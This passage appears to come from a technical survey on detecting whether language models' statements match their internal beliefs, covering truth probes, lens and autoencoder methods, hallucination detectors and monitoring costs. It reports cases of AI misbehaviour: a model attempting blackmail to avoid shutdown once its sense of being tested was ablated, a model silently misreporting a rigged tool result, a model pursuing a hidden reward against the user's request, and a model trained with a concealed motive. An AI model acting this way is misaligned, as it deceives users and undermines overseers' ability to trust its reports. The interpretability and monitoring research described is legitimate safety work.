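| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most damaging results are in the last column, where all the older probes in the table ranked "[11]" above "(13)". They therefore seem to detect obedience at least as much as truth. The only older probe in the study that passed this test, which is not in the table, gave backwards answers on other tests.

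To repair this, von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts plus questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly. Each of these questions was paired with both a right and a wrong reply, labeled by truth. The obedient and likely reply is the false one, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a shortcut. Its perfect scores in two of the last three columns are therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters. The new probe may still have other weaknesses. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the last tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the role prompt, so something else must have caused the low score.

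The experimenters kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. Their results therefore can't show whether the repaired probe follows the model's default belief or the truth, which differ whenever the model is mistaken.

It isn't obvious that a probe for matching claims to beliefs should ignore the role the model is playing. If we want to know whether a model playing a flat-earther is misleading users, we should compare its statement with its default belief. But the statement itself probably depends on what the model represents the flat-earther as believing. Someone who looked only for the default belief would find "the Earth is round" and miss the state that produced the statement.

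### When the probe and the answer disagree

Suppose the model writes "pounds" and a good probe indicates that it believes "euros". It is tempting to call this a lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, distinguished three ways in which such a disagreement can arise:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer confidently, while the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept the quotation marks because this alone doesn't show any intention to mislead.
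- Heterogeneity: the model's answers are better on some questions and the probe's on others.

They compared the models' answers with the probe's on three sets of questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small models for their time. Confident contradictions were common on only one set, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, either the model or the probe was uncertain. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

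The probe's advantage may also come from its training, since it learned from many labeled examples of each kind of question, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets. These results are too old to show how often current models deceive, but the three categories still apply. A disagreement about the euro is evidence of a lie only if the model and the probe are both confident and the probe has usually been right about such questions.

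### A judgement made for the test

Even a perfect probe would leave most of the matching to be done, because it shows only whether the model holds a view on a proposition that someone has already chosen. It can't find the propositions to test or show that the model used them. "France uses the euro" and "the euro replaced the franc" would both get high scores, even if the model wrote "euros" from a learned word association without using either proposition.

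The test can also produce the judgement it is meant to detect, because running the pair makes the model process new text. A model may first work out whether visitors need euros while reading the test sentence, and the probe will then find a judgement that played no part in the original claim. Similarly, in the studies of boxes and their contents, the model assembled the relevant information only once the text named a box. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to assess correctness changes the truth direction, which suggests that the request changes what the model computes.

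Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much the surrounding text affects probes' truth judgments. The probability a probe assigns to "The children are wet" should rise after "Four children are playing in some water", and the probes tested generally responded to relevant premises. But the probes also responded to unrelated premises and to random characters. Moving a claim into a different context to test it can therefore change the result.

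Keeping the original conversation helps because a model's activations depend only on the text so far. Running the same text again reproduces the activations from when the model wrote it, and only the negation is new. But the probe reads activations at the end of the sentence, several words after the model chose "euros". It may therefore detect the model's judgement of a sentence it has just written rather than the belief that led the model to write it.

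### Steering the judgement

A judgement of this kind can still affect what the model does next. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when models take back wrong answers without being asked. They gave models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", followed by a wrong answer such as Hillary Clinton, and let the models continue. They kept only wrong answers the model could recognise as wrong. For example, it had to say correctly where Clinton was born when asked separately.

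Llama 3.1 8B retracted only 26% of these wrong answers. To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated questions and applied them at the end of each answer. The probes were poor at predicting whether the answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. The model apparently had stored Clinton's birthplace but still represented her as a correct answer when the probe was applied. This is also direct evidence that asking about a belief in a separate conversation can give a different result from probing for it during the original one.

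Next they changed the model's internal state. They subtracted the average activation on incorrect answers from the average on correct ones to get a direction, then added or subtracted that direction at the last token of the answer in layers 6 to 14. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of questions. The shares of correct answers retracted were calculated from the reported precision and recall.

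| Steering | Birthplace questions: wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Questions about celebrities' parents: wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 15% | 4% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 93% | 87% | 77% | 83% |
| Towards "correct" | 0.7% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

The direction came from different questions and had nothing to do with retraction, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the direction. Two other models of similar size behaved the same way on the birthplace questions. By contrast, ordinary measures of uncertainty barely predicted retraction.

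Some of steering's effect comes from changing whether the model keeps writing. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the birthplace questions. Steering towards "correct" raised this to 99%, and steering towards "incorrect" reduced it to almost nothing. But steering still had an effect when Yang and Jia forced the model to continue by adding the word "is". The share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 57% to 97% with steering towards "incorrect", and fell to 32% with steering towards "correct". Copying only the information that later tokens retrieve from the answer through attention reproduced nearly all of this effect.

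They also tried the method on 188 mathematics problems that the model had got wrong. Steering towards "incorrect" around the first mistake led to the right final answer in 38% of them. Steering towards "correct" did so in 18%, so some of the improvement may come from merely disturbing the model.

In the table's second row, steering made the model retract right answers almost as often as wrong ones. It changed the model's general judgment of its answer, not the belief that Clinton was born in Chicago, so the experiment is far from a test of one claim. A retraction is also a new claim about an earlier one, so the experiment shows what the retraction depends on but not why the model named Clinton in the first place.

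Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened earlier, just before the word that makes a sentence true or false. After "The city of Riga is located in", shifting the activation along a truth direction changed the probability of "Latvia" differently from the probability of a random alternative of the same length. This comes closer to matching a statement to the belief it depends on, but the direction still isn't specific to any one fact.

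To test the euro claim, a researcher would have to change what the model represents about France's currency by the time it chooses "euros", and measure how much less likely "euros" becomes relative to "pounds". The same change should not affect the claim about opening hours, and changing the belief about the franc should not affect the choice of "euros".

Schouten and colleagues come closest to changing one proposition at a time. They moved the representation of a premise along the truth direction and measured whether the representation of a conclusion moved along it too. Their results suggest that the direction plays some part in the inference from premise to conclusion. A researcher could similarly put "France uses the euro" in the prompt, shift its representation towards false, and check whether the model's advice to visitors still includes bringing euros. But this would test a premise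 supplied in the prompt, where it forms a complete sentence and the researcher can intervene at its end. There is no such sentence when the model recalls the currency from its weights, and none of these experiments reversed the truth value of a single recalled fact.

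## Translating internal states into words

A contrast-pair probe can only test a proposition that somebody has written down, and a dictionary lookup can only find concepts that have a feature. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation into words without either restriction. The Jacobian lens ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say it. A natural language autoencoder writes a few paragraphs about the activation. Either one might suggest a belief behind "You will need euros" that the researcher hadn't thought of.

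### Words the model is disposed to say

An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works reasonably well in late layers, but the results from earlier layers are mostly uninterpretable because those layers don't represent things in the same coordinates as the final layer.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that swapped Spanish for French inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose we slightly change the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The final state of the residual stream then changes at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is roughly linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. For each layer, they computed the average Jacobian

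J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens then reads an activation as

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual normalisation. A high score for "France" means that, on average across contexts, an activation like this one makes the model more likely to say "France", either now or later.

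The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. In a question about capitals, a representation of France might mainly make the model say "Paris". Over a thousand unrelated prompts, these prompt-specific effects should mostly average out, leaving the representation's general tendency to make the model mention France.

Each token now has its own direction at each layer, so nobody has to label the directions. In Sonnet 4.5, the lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switched to the next word of the output. In the layers between, about 25 directions were typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can express, and we can call it the word space. It accounted for less than 10% of the variance.

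The lists can contain steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

### Swapping an unspoken step

To test whether the model uses the concepts on the list, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged pairs of them. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

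c = V⁺h
h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the activation's coordinates along the two directions, and σ exchanges them. An activation with a coordinate of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" ends up with 0.5 and 3. Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers. When the swap is applied at every token, the model answers 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping in a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that matched the alternative in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

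The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would just insert the new answer. To test this, the experimenters also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out the number of legs.

The experimenters also built a representation of each middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing in different ways. Only 10% to 15% of each representation's variance lay in the word space. Swapping just that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the concept's word-space coordinates fixed. So the model's reasoning seems to depend mainly on the small part of the representation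 inside the word space.

The same swap can change answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures came when the original concept was already weak on the list.

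This is encouraging for the euro claim, since a belief about France should affect more than one answer. But some computations don't depend on the word space. When the experimenters removed the ten most active directions at each token, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to near zero in the strongest version, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. The lens therefore has a good chance of revealing France if the model goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to the euro, but the model may not use the word space if it has learned to go straight from the tower to the euro.

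In another experiment, the lens helped to show that both a statement and a decision depended on something like a belief. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns it will soon be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. In 71% of runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the experimenters removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The drop in how often it called the scenario a test is weak evidence of a change in belief, because removing a word's direction would make the model less likely to write that word whatever it believed. The blackmail is stronger evidence, because the experimenters hadn't removed any direction chosen for its connection with blackmail.

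### What the word list leaves out

The lens has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* scores whole phrases instead. To check that the ranking depends on the activation, it keeps the candidate phrases fixed and swaps in a different activation.

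A more basic limitation is that a list has no grammar, so it may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested whether the word space contains the binding that distinguishes "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model" (*A Bag of Concepts?*, 2026).

They used sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", varying who acts on whom separately from who comes first. They trained linear probes on different parts of the activation at the end of the sentence to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted on, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The word-space part consisted of the 16 lens directions that best fitted each activation. For comparison, they used a random subspace of the same rank.

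| Model | Word space | Random subspace | Everything outside the word space | Full residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

The activations clearly contain information about roles, but the word space contains no more of it than a random subspace does. Probes that can detect more complex patterns did no better.

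However, the high figures in the last column did not carry over when probes trained on two pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, had to classify a third pair. At the end of the sentence, accuracy fell to 0.283 for the full residual stream and 0.320 for the word space, both well below chance. At the person's own token, it was 0.594 to 0.644 for the full stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for the word space. So the experimenters did not have a good general way to read who did what to whom, even from the full stream.

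Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering. If steering changes the role that the model represents for the doctor, its effect should differ between sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the doctor is acted on. If it just makes the answer "doctor" more likely, the effect should be similar in both. On the two Gemma models, steering changed which person the model named, but the difference between the two kinds of sentence was no larger than when the researchers steered with a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence.

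This negative result is weak because the editing method failed its strength check. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" with the lens should have raised the probability of "nurse" by at least 0.05, but it changed the probability by only 0.0001 to 0.0048. The edits may have been too weak because they applied to only one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts at every token over a band of layers.

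Ablation specifically damaged binding in only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Removing the ten most active lens directions at the person's token reduced its accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Accuracy on questions about which person fitted a professional description stayed at 0.920, and removing a random subspace did almost nothing. The result held for three versions of the lens, but the same ablation at the end of the sentence had no effect. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, which may explain the difference. Oddly, removing the word space can damage binding even though probes find little role information in it. Perhaps the model needs something else from that space to retrieve the role.

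A small pilot experiment from August 2026 had a related problem. The experimenter asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B questions likely to produce politically approved answers, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign country, and paired each with a harmless counterpart, such as the same question about Iceland. The experimenter then tested whether relevant words missing from the answer were stronger in the lens for the sensitive questions. For proper nouns, this separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. But questions about China that touched on no guideline gave 89% of the same signal, so the lens seems to have detected the topic rather than a concealed opinion.

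If training the model to give the approved answers had changed its belief, the signal should have weakened, but it rose to 130% of its original level. The increase is hard to interpret because the experimenter didn't check whether any belief had changed, and used only one model and one run per condition. The first result is easier to understand, because "Taiwan" would be on the list whether the model represents it as a country or as a province.

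### From an activation to a sentence and back

Sentences can express what a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to write them. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to produce the original activation. If R(z) is its attempt, training minimises the average of

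‖h − R(z)‖².

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation h comes from. Neither copy can do its job at first, so both first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of many pieces of text. The verbaliser learns to write each summary from the activation at the text's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary.

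In the main stage, the verbaliser writes its own explanations and learns by reinforcement, with the reward −‖h − R(z)‖². The reconstructor learns from the same explanations at the same time. The researchers track progress as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

This was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, but the starting summaries and a penalty for drifting too far keep the text in ordinary English. Shuffling an explanation's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two models had not developed a private code.

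One case comes close to matching a statement to its source. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the features for the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

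An explanation can also serve as a way to intervene. The researcher edits the text, runs both versions through the reconstructor and steers the model with the difference:

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z)
h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. In one example, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, the carrots to cheese, and the rhyme "habit" to "house" made the model switch to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

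The next experiment is better evidence about beliefs. The system prompt revealed that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The experimenters edited the explanation to describe even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with the difference at a single token of the system prompt made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than steering with a random vector did. In the rabbit experiment, the edit might just have promoted the word "mouse". Here the edit concerned rewards but changed which number the model chose, so the choice seems to have depended on what the model represented about the reward.

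Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether the method helps uncover a hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent then tried to identify the motive. Without access to the training data, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The motive affected many answers, which gave the agent more chances to notice it than a belief behind a single sentence would.

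### Invented details

The explanations often contain plainly false claims. In the rabbit example, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Readers can easily catch these errors by comparing the explanation with the text, but an invented statement about what the model believes would be much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than specific ones, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement from an explanation usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

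Anthropic therefore advises reading the explanations for themes rather than single claims, and confirming findings with other methods. This is sensible, but it removes much of the advantage that sentences have over lists of words. For example, an explanation might contain the specific claim "France uses the euro", but its theme might be European travel and money, which a dictionary lookup could also have suggested.

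Better reconstruction won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstructing an activation from a sentence shows only that the sentence contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser produces "a tourist exchanging francs" whenever the text is about paying for things in France. The reconstructor can learn to map this phrase to the right activation, even if the text doesn't mention francs and the model represents the euro as France's currency.

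Experiments support this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that produced implausible claims at the start of its training. By the end, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard version's. The judge may be unreliable, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. The paper also cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

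It isn't clear whether training makes invented details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful for predicting what a model would do.

Chen traces part of the problem to the reward, which scores one reconstructed activation at a time. If each activation were a single number, one explanation might fit only the values −1 and 1, and another might fit a smooth spread around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess for both would be 0, with the same average error, so the two explanations would earn the same reward even though they allow different activations. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the full distribution of activations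 that fit an explanation and rewards the verbaliser when the real activation is likely under that distribution. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

### Two beliefs in competition

A researcher can ask which of two given answers an activation favours, instead of asking for a full description of it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this with activations taken from a model as it reasoned towards an answer. They inserted each activation in place of the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the continuation mentioned Paris, for example, they counted Paris as present in that activation.

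The dominance of a candidate b is the share of positions i and layers ℓ in which it is present:

BD(b) = average over i and ℓ of ψ(hᵢ,ℓ, b),

where ψ is 1 if the candidate appears in any continuation and 0 otherwise. To compare two candidates, they subtracted one dominance from the other.

They applied this to factual questions that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer correctly. The table shows the median dominance of the true answer minus that of a false one.

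| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the false answer neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| States the false answer as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributes it to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributes it to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Mentioning the false answer had a much smaller effect than asserting it, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a word. It also moved in the expected direction when the source became more reliable. In both models, it tended to favour the answer the model then gave.

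To test whether the model's answer depended on the candidates represented in its activations, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found an activation in which only the rejected candidate was present. They added it repeatedly during the reasoning and stopped before the final answer. This shifted the final logits in the expected direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the candidate. Chance would give 50%, and they counted shifts that didn't change the answer. The model also kept writing its reasoning during the intervention, so part of the effect may have come through the words it wrote.

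For the euro claim, the method could follow "euros" and "pounds" through a long passage of reasoning, which would be useful if the model switched answers partway through. But these are concepts, which the study calls beliefs because they are possible answers to a question. To find out that "euros" depended on France, a researcher would have to come up with France as a candidate and then test its effect on the model's choice of currency. The method also compares only two candidates at a time, and both have to be expressible in words.

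### Training a model to predict interventions

The methods so far produce a description first and may follow it with an intervention. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reversed this order by using the results of interventions to train a model's explanations. In one task, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". A second copy of the model, the explainer, received the prompt, the inserted activation and its location. It had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what.

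In another task, the prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what the model would answer without the hint. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

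The untrained model could hardly do either task, so its ordinary explanations of its own answers deserve little trust. After training, Qwen predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, which suggests Qwen was using some knowledge of its own workings. In a third task, describing what a given feature responds to, models similar to the target also did better. Training on about 0.8% of that task's data gave 71% to 89% of the final performance, depending on the test.

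These explanations are claims about dependence. Running the intervention shows whether a claim such as "The answer would change to Italy" is true. A researcher could ask a trained explainer which of many replacements would turn "euros" into "yen", then carry out only the most promising ones. However, the explainer doesn't choose the replacement or state what it represents, and its answer about activations was wrong in more than a third of cases. Li and colleagues say that such explanations must always be validated against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

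### From a description to a dependence

A sentence can describe an activation correctly without describing anything that affects the model's output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which also tests explanations by reconstruction, defines an explanation as faithful if its individual claims are faithful, whether or not it describes what the model goes on to compute. In the Spanish experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, for example, "the text is in Spanish" would have been a true description even in the tasks where the model didn't use its representation of the language.

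Suppose an explanation at the word "need" reads "a traveller going to France, where prices are in euros". To test it, a researcher could change "France" to "Japan", keep "euros", and steer with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the model then writes "yen", it can't have got that word from the edited text. The reconstructor might still have added a tendency to mention yen along with everything else it associates with Japan, so it would help to check that the same vector also changes the model's answers about the country's capital and language.

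Changing "France" to "Germany" is a good control, because the model should still write "euros". If it doesn't, the intervention has probably disrupted the computation more generally, and "yen" in the first test would be weaker evidence.

If the model keeps writing "euros" after the change to Japan, the result is harder to interpret. The claim may not depend on France, the model may have a second route from the tower to the euro, or the edit may have missed the relevant state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their rabbit edits often failed because the plan mattered more at another layer, was spread over several tokens, or was reconstructed imperfectly.

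## Doing the matching while the model is writing

Matching claims to beliefs during generation allows less time than studying a single sentence afterward, when a researcher can rerun the model many times. Anyone doing this during generation has to choose which tokens to read, how much to compute at each one, and whether to show users the text before the check finishes.

### When a claim becomes definite

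The model has to choose "euros" as it processes "need". A reader can't yet know that a claim about money is coming, because "You will need" might continue with "patience". The model can also change the claim at the end, for example by adding "unless you pay by card".

The content of other claims isn't fixed until their last token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "born in 2002", where the final "02" may be the only wrong token.

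The relevant state seems to appear earlier in some models than in others. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model usually got this right, and features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Switching such features off made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, the larger models represented the rhyme at the end of the first line, but showed little sign of preparing for it in the words leading up to the rhyme word. Planning several tokens ahead was rare in all these models, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represented rhyme words a whole line in advance. Reading the state a few tokens before the deciding word might therefore be enough for a small model but not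 for a large one.

A researcher can save the activations at every token and choose among them once the claim is complete. To find what caused a word, the researcher needs activations from the tokens before it, not from the end of the claim. At two bytes per number, a residual stream of width 5,120 takes about 10 kilobytes per token at each layer, so a 2,000-token answer from a 60-layer model would take about 1.2 gigabytes. Saving only the text and rerunning the model later takes less storage, but it works only as long as someone keeps the old weights.

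A check that needs the complete claim can't finish until the model has written it. The operator can hold each claim back until the check is done, or show it immediately and flag it afterwards. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, holding back a 20-token claim delays it by 0.4 seconds plus the time for the check. The operator can correct advice after the user has read it, so the delay is easier to justify when the model is about to do something that a late warning can't undo, such as deleting a file.

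### Catching invented names as they appear

Obeso and colleagues avoided most of this wait by checking entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole claims. An entity has clear boundaries in the text, so a probe can score it token by token. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the entities in long answers as supported or not. They then used these labels to train a linear probe near the end of the network to estimate the probability that each token belonged to an invented entity. Later in training, the probe had to give a high score to only one token in each invented entity, which could be a token like the "02".

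On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90, while measures of the model's uncertainty reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented ones and the second version caught 72%. Errors in the labels make these figures less certain. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

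Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model in the middle of an answer and make it output an "I don't know" response. Reducing invented answers by a meaningful amount this way also removed about half of the correct ones.

Later detectors haven't removed the problem. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network on Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of fabrications caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%.

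Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how quickly detectors flag an invented passage. The detectors used statistics of the text and the model's output probabilities instead of activations, and were allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. Every detector missed more than two thirds of the invented passages. When the best detector caught one, it did so 11 to 13 tokens after the passage began. The passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so the alarm typically came around the time the passage ended.

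These detectors look for claims that are likely to be false but don't identify which beliefs a claim depends on, which is their main limitation for matching. They can also miss a false relation between real things, as in "France uses the pound". Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detects inventions in another model's text almost as well as in that model's own text, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe therefore seems to respond mostly to how plausible the text is, and less to anything particular to the model that wrote it. Such a probe is still good enough for choosing which claims to examine more closely.

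### What each reading costs

The estimates below are for a model with 27 billion weights and a residual stream of width 5,120, and a verbaliser the same size as the model. If the model uses every weight once per token, each token takes about 27 billion multiplications. The estimates leave out the computation for attending to earlier tokens and the time spent moving data around the hardware, which can matter a great deal in practice.

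| Reading | Extra multiplications | Compared with normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 5,120 per token | 0.00002% |
| 1,000 chosen dictionary features at one layer | 5.1 million per token | 0.02% |
| Encoder for a million features at one layer | 5.1 billion per token | 19% |
| Contrast pair for a 20-token claim (40 more tokens) | 1.1 trillion per claim | 2 times the cost of writing the claim |
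| Verbaliser writing 300 tokens at one position | 8.1 trillion per position | 15 times the cost of writing the claim |
| Verbaliser at all 20 positions | 162 trillion per claim | 300 times the cost of writing the claim |

The encoder's computation seems manageable for one layer, but reading all 60 layers would take about 307 billion multiplications per token, 11 times as many as the model itself needs. Computing only chosen features takes far fewer, but the researcher then has to guess in advance which concepts will matter.

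The contrast pair takes half as much computation if the conversation already contains the claim in the right words, because only the negation is new. It is also faster than the number of multiplications suggests, because a model can process the tokens of a given text in parallel. A verbaliser has to write its 300 tokens one after another, which takes six seconds at 50 tokens per second. Anthropic says its verbaliser is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

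The compute and memory needed for an attribution graph are harder to estimate, because they depend on how many features are active. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program that needs one backward pass through the model for each node it explains. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the table of possible edges grows with the square of that length. The program needs at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for a 2-billion-parameter model and up to 40 for larger ones. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses this program on a 2-billion-parameter model, keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, a limit that many ordinary conversations would exceed before the model had answered.

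Measured times vary enormously:

- *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports about 10 milliseconds and 1 gigabyte of accelerator memory in a small setting. The more accurate of its two kinds of graph took longer than exactly recomputing the interventions it was supposed to predict.
- *ADAG* (2026) reports tracing 10,000 mathematics prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100 GPUs, or roughly 8.6 GPU-seconds each. It uses the model's own neurons, so it needs no transcoder.
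- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one smaller GPU, including the automatic grouping of features.

Turning the edges into something readable may take much more work than computing them. Testing the result adds little by comparison. The experiments in *Circuit-Diff* (2026) took 10.3 GPU-hours for 154,345 patches, or about a quarter of a second per patch.

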